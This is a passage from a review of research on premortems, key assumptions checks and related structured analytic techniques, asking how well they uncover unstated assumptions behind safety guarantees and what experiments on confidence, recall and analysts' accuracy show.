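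Klein gives two reasons why this might work better than an ordinary discussion of risks. One is that people find more explanations for an event when they treat it as certain. Someone asked "What could go wrong?" can reasonably answer "Not much", but not once the leader has said that the project failed. Klein calls this way of thinking prospective hindsight and cites a 1989 experiment to support it.

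The other explanation is social. A person who raises a serious problem in a normal planning meeting may look disloyal or negative, but in a premortem everyone is assigned to find problems, so a person who lists none seems unhelpful. Klein adds that people feel valued when they point out a weakness that nobody else has mentioned.

These explanations make different predictions. If certainty is what helps, a person working alone should benefit from imagining a failure. The social benefit requires a group whose members have been holding something back, so an experiment on strangers with no stake in a plan would probably fail to detect most of that benefit.

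Two features of the procedure matter for checking completeness. The project manager, who may be the most attached to the plan, decides what to do about the reasons. Also, each person reads out only reasons that others have not given, so the final list doesn't show how many people thought of each one. A team that wants to estimate how much it has missed would need to keep the original sheets.

### Working back from a conclusion or from a failure

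In a key assumptions check, people work back from a conclusion to the premises it needs, while in a premortem they work back from an imagined failure to its causes. By 2001, the CIA's notes included an exercise similar to the premortem, "Thinking Backwards". Analysts suppose that the danger has occurred, for example that revolutionary violence has undermined a government, and work out who would have had to do what, when, how and why.

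A team doing the key assumptions check on the proof about the car and the wall would ask what must be true for the car never to touch the wall. They would probably list the proof's three premises, see that the conclusion follows from them, and stop. In a premortem, the leader would instead announce that the car had hit the wall, and many drivers would write down "it couldn't brake fast enough" as one of their first explanations.

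Someone has to convert each cause of failure into the assumption it violates. For example, "It couldn't brake fast enough" becomes "the car reaches any ordered speed at once", which is missing from the list. "The controller froze for five seconds" adds nothing to the list, because it violates the listed assumption that the controller acts again within T seconds. The useful causes are those that could occur while every listed assumption held, because they are counterexamples to the claim that the list is complete.

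The key assumptions check has an advantage over the premortem when the reasoning is informal. As in the Iraq case, a team can notice that its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, and so learn that a premise is missing before anyone has identified it. A premortem gives no such warning, because people stop when they run out of ideas, even if there are causes they haven't thought of. But if a guarantee has a formal proof, a proof checker has already looked for such gaps, so imagining a physical failure is probably more productive.

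### Unsaid and unthought assumptions

Klein's best-known example comes from a project to give military air-campaign planners advanced computer algorithms. In the premortem, a team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would not run easily on some laptops used in the field, so it would take hours when users needed quick results. The team member thought the project was impractical without a workaround. The algorithm's developers had already created a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted the shortcut, and Klein reports that the project was highly successful.

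The plan assumed the software would run fast enough on the laptops in the field. At least one person in the room knew, or could quickly work out, that this was false, and the developers had the solution. The premortem brought out information the team already had.

This assumption was *unsaid*, meaning that somebody present knew about it but had not mentioned it. An *unthought* assumption has not occurred to anybody present. RAND's suppressed assumptions are unsaid, but people also leave assumptions unsaid for more innocent reasons, such as thinking that everyone knows, that the matter is outside their responsibility, or that somebody more senior must have considered it.

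A premortem is well suited to finding unsaid assumptions because each person writes alone before hearing what the others think, and because criticism is expected. A key assumptions check can find them too, but it protects nervous participants less if the group discusses premises aloud from the beginning. Klein's version of the premortem doesn't fully protect them either, because people write privately but then read their reasons to colleagues, so someone who fears punishment can write down something harmless. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching American intelligence officers that silence is their only job security. A half-hour exercise is unlikely to overcome that fear, although anonymous written answers might help.

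With some unthought assumptions, the team has all the necessary facts but has not put them together. The designers of the early-warning station at Thule knew that the moon rises, and they could presumably have worked out that it would reflect their radar. Either technique could in principle have led them to the problem. In a check, they could have asked what must be true for a strong radar echo to mean missiles. In a premortem, they could have supposed that the station had given a false alarm and asked what else was in the sky.

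In other cases nobody present has the necessary knowledge, and neither technique can supply it. The people who proved the Lean compression library correct might have written "a bug in the runtime" during a premortem, but that would have been a general worry rather than a specific assumption they could correct. It took extensive testing to find the actual fault. Recording a general worry is still worthwhile, because it can help a team decide what to test.

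A long list from a premortem is therefore weak evidence that a team has found everything. A team may list twenty items because the exercise got people to share what they knew, yet still miss the assumptions that none of them could have recognized. Klein's examples mostly show that premortems help people share what they know. They are successes that Klein selected, and they don't count what the teams missed.

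Whether an assumption is merely unsaid or has not been thought of depends on who is in the group. A brake engineer who joins a team of mathematicians may already know of assumptions that the mathematicians would never think of, so the exercise only has to get the engineer to mention them. Outsiders can be especially useful because experts are often slow to notice that a familiar pattern has broken. In Jack Davis's essay, an analyst who failed to foresee the fall of the Berlin Wall recalls a "nearly perfect correlation" between colleagues' depth of expertise and how long they took to see what was happening.

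Inviting an outsider does not ensure that the experts will listen. Before the 1973 war, the chairman of the intelligence agencies' Warning Committee was ready to sound an alarm in two successive weekly reports. Both times, the chairman called in the CIA's Middle East experts, heard that war was unlikely, and gave way because they knew the region better. An outsider examining a safety guarantee will usually know less about the system than its builders, so the team should write the outsider's reasons on the list before the builders can explain them away.

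## What experiments on the premortem have found

The successes Klein describes do not show how the same teams would have done without a premortem. To find out, researchers have to give some people a premortem and others a different exercise, then compare the results. In *The premortem*, an online review of this research, Collins calls the literature thin. Most of the experiments do not measure whether people found the problems that mattered.

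### The 30 percent claim

The most quoted number about premortems comes from *Back to the future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), published 18 years before Klein's article. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Collins points out that the experimenters did not assess the quality of those reasons.

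Klein reports the result differently, writing that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The word "correctly" is a mistake, because the experimenters only counted the reasons people gave and did not check whether they were correct.

Later accounts have altered the claim further. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 position paper from an association of contractors at US Department of Energy facilities, describes an increase of up to 30 percent in the ability to identify risks. The Alliance for Decision Education gives it as a 30 percent chance of correctly identifying future outcomes, which is a different quantity. According to FM magazine's *The premortem* (2012), the experimenters themselves suggested only that looking back from an imagined future might improve decisions.

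Counting a team's reasons for failure without checking them doesn't show how many of a guarantee's assumptions the team has found. Suppose a guarantee has 20 relevant assumptions, and a team in an ordinary discussion lists ten reasons for failure, eight of which point to different relevant assumptions. Its recall is 8/20, or 40%, and its precision is 80%. With 30 percent more reasons, the team would have 13. If the three extra reasons each point to a new relevant assumption, recall rises to 11/20, or 55%, and the team still misses nine. If all three are irrelevant, recall stays at 40% and precision falls to 8/13, or about 62%. The 1989 result is consistent with either case.

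### Confidence in the plan

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem itself in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (2010). They had 178 university students evaluate a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak in one of five ways, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. Collins reports that the premortem lowered students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group.

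The cons-only group is the most informative comparison because those students were also looking for faults. The premortem added the instruction to treat failure as a fact, so the result supports Klein's view that certainty helps. Another possible explanation is that being told to imagine the plan had failed led students to suspect, reasonably, that it was a bad plan or that the experimenter wanted to hear doubts about it.

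Less confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. The experiment didn't test this, because it compared groups of students with each other rather than comparing their confidence with the plan's actual results. The later rise in confidence could also mislead a team checking a list of assumptions. Finding a solution to every problem on the list is a good reason to worry less about those problems, but not about any the team hasn't listed.

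Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, tested whether the exercise has to be about failure. They asked 53 students to imagine an email from their university's computer staff, giving them five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. The students rated their confidence in this plan from 0 to 100. One group then imagined that the plan had failed completely and gave reasons, a second imagined that it had succeeded completely and gave reasons, and a third did an unrelated task. When everyone rated the plan again, confidence had fallen more in the group that imagined failure than in the other two (F(2,51) = 4.02, p = .024). The difference was about four-fifths of a standard deviation (d = .81), which psychologists usually call large.

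The students who imagined success also treated an outcome as certain, but their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the students who did the unrelated task, so certainty alone does not seem to lower confidence. Together with the influenza experiment, this suggests that looking for causes of failure makes people less confident, and that also treating the failure as certain lowers their confidence further.

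In a second experiment, Keysor and colleagues had 43 students do a premortem either alone or with a group stage, and found no significant difference in confidence. The two statistics they give (F = 0.85 and p = .772) do not match, but neither suggests an effect. With so few students, the experiment would probably have missed anything but a large difference. The students also had no stake in the imaginary password policy, so the experiment could hardly have detected the social benefit that Klein describes.

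The poster concludes that a small change in procedure led to better idea generation. However, it gives results only for confidence and for how well students thought they understood the plan. It leaves the number of reasons and solutions to future studies.

The difficulty of listing reasons may also affect people's confidence. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) proposed that thinking of 12 ways to fail has the same effect as thinking of three ways to succeed, because people struggle to come up with 12 and take the difficulty as a sign that failure is unlikely. They tested the idea on students' judgments about a real exam. If the idea is right, a leader who demands a dozen reasons a plan could fail from everyone might get a longer list but make the team more complacent.

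### Blaming the weather

The largest samples come from *Problems with Premortems*, which Gandhi (2021) presented as a poster and Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) published in the *Academy of Management Proceedings*. The work consists of three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total:

| Task | Participants |
|---|---|
| Predicting the NBA basketball playoffs | 937 |
| Predicting fantasy football results | 708 |
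| Meeting a personal health goal | 615 |
| Solving anagrams (pilot) | 85 |

Participants recruited online made a prediction or set a goal. Those in the premortem group imagined a bad outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good outcome, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or skipped the exercise. Everyone could then try to improve their results, for example by researching the question or changing their prediction.

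The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining a good outcome. It also made people more likely to attribute the result to things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less likely to mention their own skill or effort. Gandhi found no difference between the groups in whether people took action.

The poster calls this shift a self-serving bias. Some of the excuses were probably accurate, since people who predict basketball games have no control over the players. But participants' knowledge cannot easily explain the difference between the groups, because everyone in a study faced the same kind of task. People seem to look for different causes for a failure than for a success.

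The bias could help a team list a safety guarantee's assumptions about its environment, but the team may do worse with assumptions about its own work, such as that it wrote the right specification. A team that blamed only hackers and faulty hardware, for example, would have overlooked the specification error in the encryption routine that AI agents had proved correct. The leader could ask for another round of reasons limited to the team's own mistakes, although Gandhi's studies did not test this.

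Some advice on premortems would make a list of assumptions worse. The Alliance for Decision Education tells teams to discard scenarios they can't control, such as natural disasters. This may save a project team time, but the designers of the early-warning station at Thule needed to know that the moon would set off their system's missile warning, even though they couldn't control the moon.

### Plans that people carried out

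*Premortem light* (2016), a talk, describes a field experiment at Michigan Technological University in which participants had to carry out the plans they evaluated. In small teams, 48 cadets from the university's military officer training program worked on six unfamiliar outdoor challenges. Each team used a short version of the premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of evaluating plans for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on a single approach less often, made significantly fewer errors and took no longer overall.

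Because each team tried both methods, the result can't be due to stronger teams getting the premortem. Counting errors in the field is also a better test than asking people how they feel about a plan. But the number of teams was small, since there were only 48 cadets. The cadets may have made fewer errors because they had noticed more hidden assumptions, or because they were more willing to change course when something went wrong.

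The cadets' result seems to conflict with Gandhi's finding about action. This may be because the cadets had to act on their plan within minutes, as a team, while Gandhi's participants worked alone and could ignore what they had written. If so, the benefit of a premortem depends partly on what people must do with the list afterward. A premortem on a safety guarantee would then need someone responsible for investigating each item.

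Researchers at Michigan Tech also compared the premortem with an exercise in which people imagine the worst-case scenario. When 72 people evaluated their own groups' plans for an engineering task, the two methods did not differ significantly in how many reasons or solutions they produced. When 82 people evaluated a complicated plan that was new to them, they gave more reasons with the premortem than with the worst-case exercise, and groups proposed more solutions than individuals did.

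In both comparisons, the two methods produced different kinds of reasons, so a team that uses both might end up with a more complete list than a team that uses either one twice. Counting the reasons from each method can miss this difference, because two lists of ten could contain anywhere from ten to twenty different reasons, depending on how much they overlap.

### The torpedo experiment

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), in *How to catch a black swan*, came closest to measuring recall, because they could compare the risks teams listed with those a real project had missed. They use "black swan" to mean a risk that is hard to predict and potentially catastrophic. In a dissertation with the same main title, Gallop (2018) observes that "risks that are unidentified are implicitly assumed and unmanaged". In other words, a team that overlooks a risk makes the unstated assumption that it will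 not occur.

The experimenters recruited 101 experienced program managers and engineers, randomly assigned them to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. All the teams then received the same plan for upgrading a torpedo that exploded only on impact. The upgrade would add a proximity fuse, which sets off the explosive when the torpedo is close enough to its target. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

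A panel of senior faculty judged the lists without knowing which technique each team had used. They scored every risk for creativity and plausibility, and every recommended change for creativity and usefulness. A risk or change counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 on both measures. The panel also checked which risks matched the black swans in the historical case behind the scenario.

Collins reports that the premortem teams identified significantly more quality risks, recommended more effective changes, and were better at finding the black swans that the historical project had missed. These are probably the three hypothesis tests on which Gallop reports that the premortem did better.

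This experiment is the best evidence that a premortem can help people find unstated assumptions. The participants were professionals doing something close to their normal work, and they were randomly assigned a technique. The panel could not favor a technique, and it had a partial answer key. The main statistical weakness is the small number of teams. Each team produced one list, so 101 people in teams of four to six produced between 17 and 25 lists, or around ten for each technique.

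The result shows which technique did better, but the better technique can still miss most of the important risks. If a project had overlooked six risks, for example, and brainstorming teams typically found one while premortem teams found two, the premortem would have doubled recall but left four risks undiscovered.

The answer key contains only risks that were eventually discovered, so a team would get no credit for finding a weakness that never caused a recorded failure. Some participants may also have known the history of torpedo fuses and recalled a problem rather than foreseen it. Random assignment should have spread these people across both techniques, so the comparison remains fair. But their knowledge would raise both groups' scores above what teams could achieve on a new system.

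The quality score is less relevant to completeness because it rewards creativity. A guarantee can fail because of an assumption that is obvious once somebody mentions it. For the toy car, "it couldn't brake fast enough" is the reason a team needs, but a panel might give it a low score for creativity.

It is also unclear which part of the premortem helped. The experimenters thought it had countered deliberate ignorance and brought out different perspectives. They had some basis for this, since observers recorded how often people offered new risks, added to someone else's idea, gave a different perspective or criticized an idea. But Klein's procedure has people write silently before anyone speaks, which group brainstorming usually does not. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found people produce fewer unique ideas when they brainstorm in groups than when they brainstorm alone.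 If Gallop's premortem teams wrote alone first, some of their advantage may have come from that step and not from imagining failure. An experimenter could check this by adding teams that write silently about what might go wrong.

### What later reviews added at Savannah River

Records from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina, give a rough upper limit on the recall of premortems in practice. The records are not from an experiment, because nobody assigned similar projects to a different technique. EFCOG analyzed 39 premortems held there over almost eight years. Participants identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session, with a range of 11 to 60. A typical session took about three hours.

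After a premortem, project staff went through the project's activities one at a time, such as design, construction and testing, and looked for further risks. The premortems found 313 (74 percent) of the 425 risks in the projects' official registers, and the later reviews found the other 112.

If everything in the registers was relevant, the premortems' recall was at most 74 percent, since both searches may have missed other risks. The premortems also came first, so every risk that both methods would have found counted as a premortem finding. We therefore can't conclude from the records that premortems are better than the later reviews, and EFCOG's claim that the technique finds risks "far more efficiently than other techniques" isn't based on a fair comparison.

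The risks that the premortems missed were about as serious as the ones they found. EFCOG graded 6 percent of the premortem risks as force majeure, meaning major events beyond anyone's control, and another 13 percent as high. It found about the same proportions of major, moderate and low risks in the later reviews. At those proportions, roughly 20 of the 112 late discoveries would be major. EFCOG suggests that the later reviews found additional risks because the staff knew more about their projects by then and had lists of topics to consider. It states that an early premortem "will never capture all the risks".

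Many of the premortem risks also never reached a register. EFCOG graded risks from 19 projects, and premortems produced an average of 34 risks per project, which would total about 650. If the 313 registered risks came from the same 19 projects, only about half of the premortem risks were registered. The rest were not necessarily worthless, because staff may have merged duplicates or dealt with some problems immediately. But a long premortem list may contain far fewer separate risks than entries.

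### How much evidence there is for each outcome

The table sorts the experimental results by what the researchers measured. It leaves out the Savannah River records because they have no comparison group.

| Outcome | Where it was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reasons | Mitchell, Russo and Pennington; two comparisons at Michigan Tech | About 30 percent more when people treat an event as certain; mixed results against imagining the worst case |
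| Quality of reasons | Gallop and colleagues | More risks that were both creative and plausible than with brainstorming |
| Confidence | Veinott and colleagues; Keysor and colleagues; Gandhi | Lower after a premortem in all three |
| Action | *Premortem light*; Gallop and colleagues; Gandhi | Fewer errors by cadets and better changes to the torpedo plan; no difference among people working alone online |
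| Recall | Gallop and colleagues | More of the risks that a real project had missed than with brainstorming |

The evidence is strongest on confidence, the outcome that matters least to completeness. More than 2,500 people took part in those experiments, and the results agree. The evidence on recall comes from 101 people, about 20 teams and one torpedo plan. Someone checking a safety guarantee can reasonably expect a premortem to make an overconfident team less sure of itself, and probably to find some assumptions that brainstorming would miss. But they could not infer from even a very high score on the torpedo plan how many assumptions were still missing from their own list.

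## What experiments on other structured analytic techniques have found

Researchers have compared the premortem with other exercises, but a search found no controlled experiments on the key assumptions check. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* suggested controlled experiments as one way to learn what such techniques contribute. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation by Stephen Coulthart, reviewed research on 12 techniques and found moderate to strong evidence for three: the analysis of competing hypotheses, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. The three did not include the key assumptions check.

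The case for the check therefore depends on its plausibility and on evidence from related techniques. People who list their premises will plausibly notice more of them than people who don't, but nobody knows how many they will still miss. The evidence from related techniques applies only where they ask people to do something similar, and most of the experiments measured whether people reached accurate judgments, not whether they found every premise.

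### Competing hypotheses

The best known of these techniques is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to stop analysts from settling on a favorite explanation and then collecting support for it. The analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece is with each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Only the negative ratings count toward an explanation's score, so one rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 ranks below one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, although nearly all the evidence favors the first. In a later step, the analyst checks whether the conclusion would change if a few critical pieces of evidence were interpreted differently.

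*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of about 14 months of experience. A random half took their organization's ACH course and then used the technique. The other half could approach the problem however they liked and took the course after the experiment.

The problem concerned a captured man who belonged to one of four fictional tribes. The analysts knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language, were in each. They also knew which of the 12 the man had. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, this was enough to calculate that there was a 46 percent chance he was from the Conda tribe, 31 percent Dengo, 15 percent Bango and 8 percent Acanda.

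The ACH group did slightly worse. Its probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the other group, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = .14). Random answers would have been off by 33. Both groups' probabilities for the four tribes also added up to far more than 100 percent, averaging 177 percent with ACH and 154 percent without it.

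ACH did help analysts recognize which characteristics were informative. Their ratings of each characteristic's usefulness had an average correlation of .68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with .17 in the other group. In the other group, analysts who rated usefulness more accurately also gave more accurate answers, but this was barely true of ACH users. Mandel and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that ACH's scoring rule gave analysts no good way to combine what they had learned about each characteristic.

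Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined what the same 50 analysts wrote while they worked. The two papers therefore describe one experiment and are not independent evidence. The denominators in the table vary because some written answers had too little detail to judge.

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
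| Considered all 12 characteristics | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took the sizes of the tribes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked whether the conclusion depended on an assumption | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The results on checking assumptions are the ones that most encourage use of the key assumptions check. Hardly anybody examined their assumptions unless told to, and most people who were told to did. But ten of the 25 ACH users skipped the step, even though they had just taken a course and had the instructions in front of them. So a team that reports having used a technique may have skipped the part that matters.

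Twenty-two of the 25 ACH users ignored the sizes of the tribes, compared with 12 of the 25 other analysts. Ignoring size amounts to assuming that the tribes are equally large, and all the analysts had been told that they were not. An analyst who made this mistake but weighed all 12 characteristics perfectly would put Acanda first, at 36 percent, when it was really the least likely. ACH users may have left the sizes out more often because the ACH table has rows for evidence about the man but no obvious place for the size of his tribe. If so, a form can lead its users to make an unstated assumption, and an audit form for a safety guarantee might do the same if it had headings for sensors and software but none for the specification.

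Most of these analysts did not use ACH as designed, as its defenders can point out. Only five of the 25 counted just the inconsistent evidence, and 19 added up both consistent and inconsistent evidence. But the experiment does test what happens when the agencies' own staff use the technique after the agencies' own training, which is what the agencies need to know.

The task was also artificial. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge this, but see no reason why ACH would help with poorly defined problems if it doesn't help with a well-defined one. Their argument is only partly convincing. ACH is supposed to help analysts think of explanations and keep track of a large file, but they needed neither kind of help here because the scenario supplied every possible explanation and all the evidence. Since nothing was missing, the experiment also cannot show whether ACH helps people find something that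 is.

Coulthart's review reached a more favorable conclusion about ACH. Mandel and colleagues consider the published version of that conclusion unwarranted, because the earlier experiments were small and some had no suitable comparison group. One of those experiments, with 24 participants, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, only in people with no experience of analysis. The layout of the table may also matter. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues gave 161 people the same kind of information in different formats. A table with explanations in rows and evidence in columns reduced confirmation bias, but the standard ACH table, which reverses them, did not.

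### Fixed steps or a flexible tool

A 2020 experiment tested whether the fixed order of steps was part of the problem. The researchers, funded by the American intelligence agencies' research arm, recruited people online who had at least a bachelor's degree and gave them case problems to work through in a web application. Some reasoned without help, some followed a typical technique with a set sequence of steps, and some used TRACE, a flexible tool that supports reasoning without imposing an order. The TRACE users produced the best reasoning.

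The researchers registered their design in advance and scored the answers with a codebook and a key for each case. Some participants could leave comments in a shared source document, a flaw that affected 40 cases in one of the comparison groups. The participants were also not professional analysts, who may already have habits that a tool could disrupt or reinforce.

Quality of reasoning is more relevant than accuracy to a search for assumptions, because a well-reasoned answer usually states more of its premises. But a flexible procedure is harder for a second team to repeat than RAND's line-by-line method for Force XXI, and repetition is valuable when nobody knows the correct answers. A reasonable compromise would be to specify what a team must produce, such as a list of assumptions with a reason for each, and let the team decide how to produce it.

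### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

In devil's advocacy, a group assigns somebody to argue against its plan. In dialectical inquiry, one subgroup presents a plan with its assumptions, another builds a rival plan on opposing assumptions, and the two argue until they agree on which assumptions to accept. Dialectical inquiry is among the experimentally tested techniques closest to the key assumptions check, because people have to state and attack assumptions.

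Earlier experiments had found that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better strategic decisions than groups that simply sought consensus. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) investigated why. Groups using either method produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member did alone, while consensus groups did not.

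This is some of the most relevant evidence for the key assumptions check, since the experimenters judged the assumptions themselves. However, they judged their quality, and a list of excellent assumptions can still be incomplete. Beating the average member is also a low standard for completeness. Suppose four people each list five of a guarantee's ten relevant assumptions, and their lists together cover eight. If the group then debates and agrees on six, it has beaten its average member but lost two assumptions its members had already found. A team searching for missing assumptions should compare its final list with everything its members wrote down separately.

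A later laboratory experiment compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternative solutions and chose a better recommendation. Devil's advocacy, the simpler exercise, may therefore be enough, at least when the aim is to widen a group's options.

The critic's sincerity also matters, since people can discount an objection when they know that someone was assigned to make it. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really disagreed with a group stimulated more and better solutions than a person playing devil's advocate. An assigned critic could also lead people to think up more arguments for their original position and so become more confident in it.

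A developer who appoints an internal critic and answers all the objections may become more certain that the list of assumptions is complete, even though the critic has only run out of objections. That false confidence would be a serious problem for a safety guarantee. Since a manager can't order somebody to doubt a guarantee sincerely, a developer can invite reviewers who already doubt it.

Coulthart's review also found that conflict tends to improve analysis, and that working face to face makes people less creative. An experiment with 21 graduate students in intelligence studies supported the second finding. Together with the research on dissent, this suggests asking skeptical reviewers for written objections before anybody meets.

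### Overcorrection and inconsistency

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence*, criticize how agencies think about error. Their first objection is that many biases have an opposite. An analyst can be overconfident or underconfident, and can hold on to a theory too long or abandon it too soon. A technique that pushes every analyst in the same direction will therefore correct some analysts' errors and worsen others'. Developers of these techniques have generally assumed that they know which way analysts err.

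Techniques that make analysts more cautious may not improve their forecasts. Mandel and colleagues cite research in which intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, so more caution would have made those forecasts worse. The premortem also lowers confidence, so the same objection applies to it.

The objection is weaker for a list of assumptions, where missing an item does more harm than adding an irrelevant one. A technique that makes people too suspicious might be a good choice for the search, as long as somebody then sorts the results.

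Chang and colleagues' second criticism is that agencies worry about bias but neglect inconsistency, where analysts with the same evidence reach different answers for no good reason. Dividing a problem into many small ratings may increase inconsistency, because analysts can differ on each rating.

Mandel and colleagues describe how analysts who largely agree about the evidence could reach different conclusions using ACH. Three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence count mildly against explanation A, and rate each −1, for a total of −5. They also agree that three pieces count more heavily against explanation B, but they differ on how strong evidence must be to deserve a −2. The first analyst rates all three −2, for a total of −6, and concludes that A is more likely. The second rates them −2, −2 and −1, which makes a tie. The third rates them all −1, for a total of −3, and concludes that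 B is more likely. (The paper accidentally swaps the first and third results, but its point is correct.)

Errors in probability estimates can be partly corrected afterwards. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaged them across all 50 analysts, which reduced the average error by 61 percent. Some of this gain was arithmetic, since averaging random answers reduced their error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random answers did not do.

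By contrast, if two analysts working separately list different assumptions, the disagreement is useful because the combined list is longer than either one. But combining lists can't recover an assumption that everybody missed, and analysts with the same training may well miss the same ones. Inconsistency is more harmful when a team decides which items to keep. Two reviewers with different ideas of "relevant" could start from the same 40 suggestions and end up with very different lists.

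### Is accuracy the right test?

Many practitioners think these experiments measure the wrong thing. In a 2009 lecture to the National Academies, Heuer argued that accuracy is a poor test of ACH, because circumstances change after a judgment and it is hard to tell whether a probability was right. He proposed judging the quality of the analysis instead. Other practitioners don't expect structured techniques to replace expertise, but value them because they make reasoning visible and may produce insights.

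This reply has some force for techniques meant to find assumptions, because an analyst can list every relevant premise and still make a bad forecast, or miss most of them and forecast well by luck. Poor accuracy therefore doesn't show that a technique is bad at finding assumptions. But practitioners who reject accuracy as a test still need another measure to show that the technique finds them.

Researchers have also tested the transparency of ACH, with discouraging results. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that did not match their own table, while all 16 of the other analysts whose work could be compared were consistent. A supervisor who read those nine tables would have learned the wrong reasons for the conclusions. A list of assumptions could mislead readers in the same way if a team wrote it to satisfy a procedure but based its decision on other premises.

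In 2010 Heuer also questioned whether ACH needed testing, since it is common sense that starting with several explanations is better than starting with one. He was inclined to ignore any experiment that didn't reproduce exactly how the agencies used it. Common sense may well be enough to conclude that a structured technique is better than nothing in some cases, but it is a much weaker basis for deciding that a list is complete, because that depends on how much the technique misses.

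### Training people to look for counterexamples

A short lesson might improve people's judgment without any structured technique. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested a lesson of about 40 minutes that combined a lecture on biases with a group exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The participants were 71 analysts, more than half of the national risk analysts in a European country, and 118 master's students. Confirmation bias fell in both groups but did not disappear.

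The experiment had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with similar questions or from learning what the researchers were looking for. The experiment also did not test ACH or a key assumptions check.

The experiment is still relevant to testing a list of assumptions, because some of its questions asked participants how they would test a rule. People doing this tend to look for cases that fit the rule and neglect cases that could break it. Testing a list of assumptions also requires looking for a case that breaks it. People who have learned to look for such cases might find more missing assumptions, though the experiment didn't measure this.

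Analysts and students rated themselves as less biased than the average person, both before and after the lesson, but their ratings were unrelated to how biased they were on the test. So a team's belief that it has searched impartially is poor evidence that it has.

### Asking the same questions of every argument

Perhaps the most relevant experiment added a search for premises to ACH. Dhami and colleagues describe this 2015 study, in which 20 students learned either standard ACH or a version called Arg-ACH. Arg-ACH required students to write out their conclusions and the premises supporting them, and gave them critical questions for testing each argument. The Arg-ACH students searched their beliefs more completely, stated their assumptions more explicitly and reasoned in a way that was easier to repeat.

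With only 20 students, the result could depend heavily on a few people, and even the more complete searches may have missed a lot. But critical questions could give the key assumptions check the procedure it lacks for finding unwritten premises. For example, when an argument relies on an expert, an analyst can ask whether the expert knows this particular subject and whether other experts agree. When an argument relies on a mathematical model, the analyst could ask what the model treats as instantaneous, which would have exposed the toy car's missing premise.

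People write the questions, so the questions will mostly cover kinds of omission that people have encountered before. The designers at Thule could have asked about every source of error known from earlier radars and still overlooked the moon, if no earlier radar had been powerful enough to detect it.

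## Whether people notice that a list is incomplete, and how to estimate what is missing

An incomplete list of assumptions would be less dangerous if its readers could tell that something was missing, because they could then keep searching or trust the guarantee less. In the 1970s, psychologists tested whether people can tell when a list of reasons a car might not start is incomplete.

### The car that would not start

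In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. It used a fault tree, a diagram that begins with a failure, in this case a car that won't start, and branches into the ways it could happen. The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

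Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups saw trees with three branches removed and were told that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. They should have moved all the failures from the missing branches into "all other problems". For example, students with the full tree attributed 19.5 percent of failures to the starting system, 14.4 percent to ignition, 5.1 percent to mischief and 7.8 percent to other problems. Students whose tree lacked the first three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8 percent to other problems, but they attributed only 14 percent.

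The experimenters repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

| Participants | Branches removed | What "other" should have been | What they gave it | If they had forgotten the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 16.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 9.7% |

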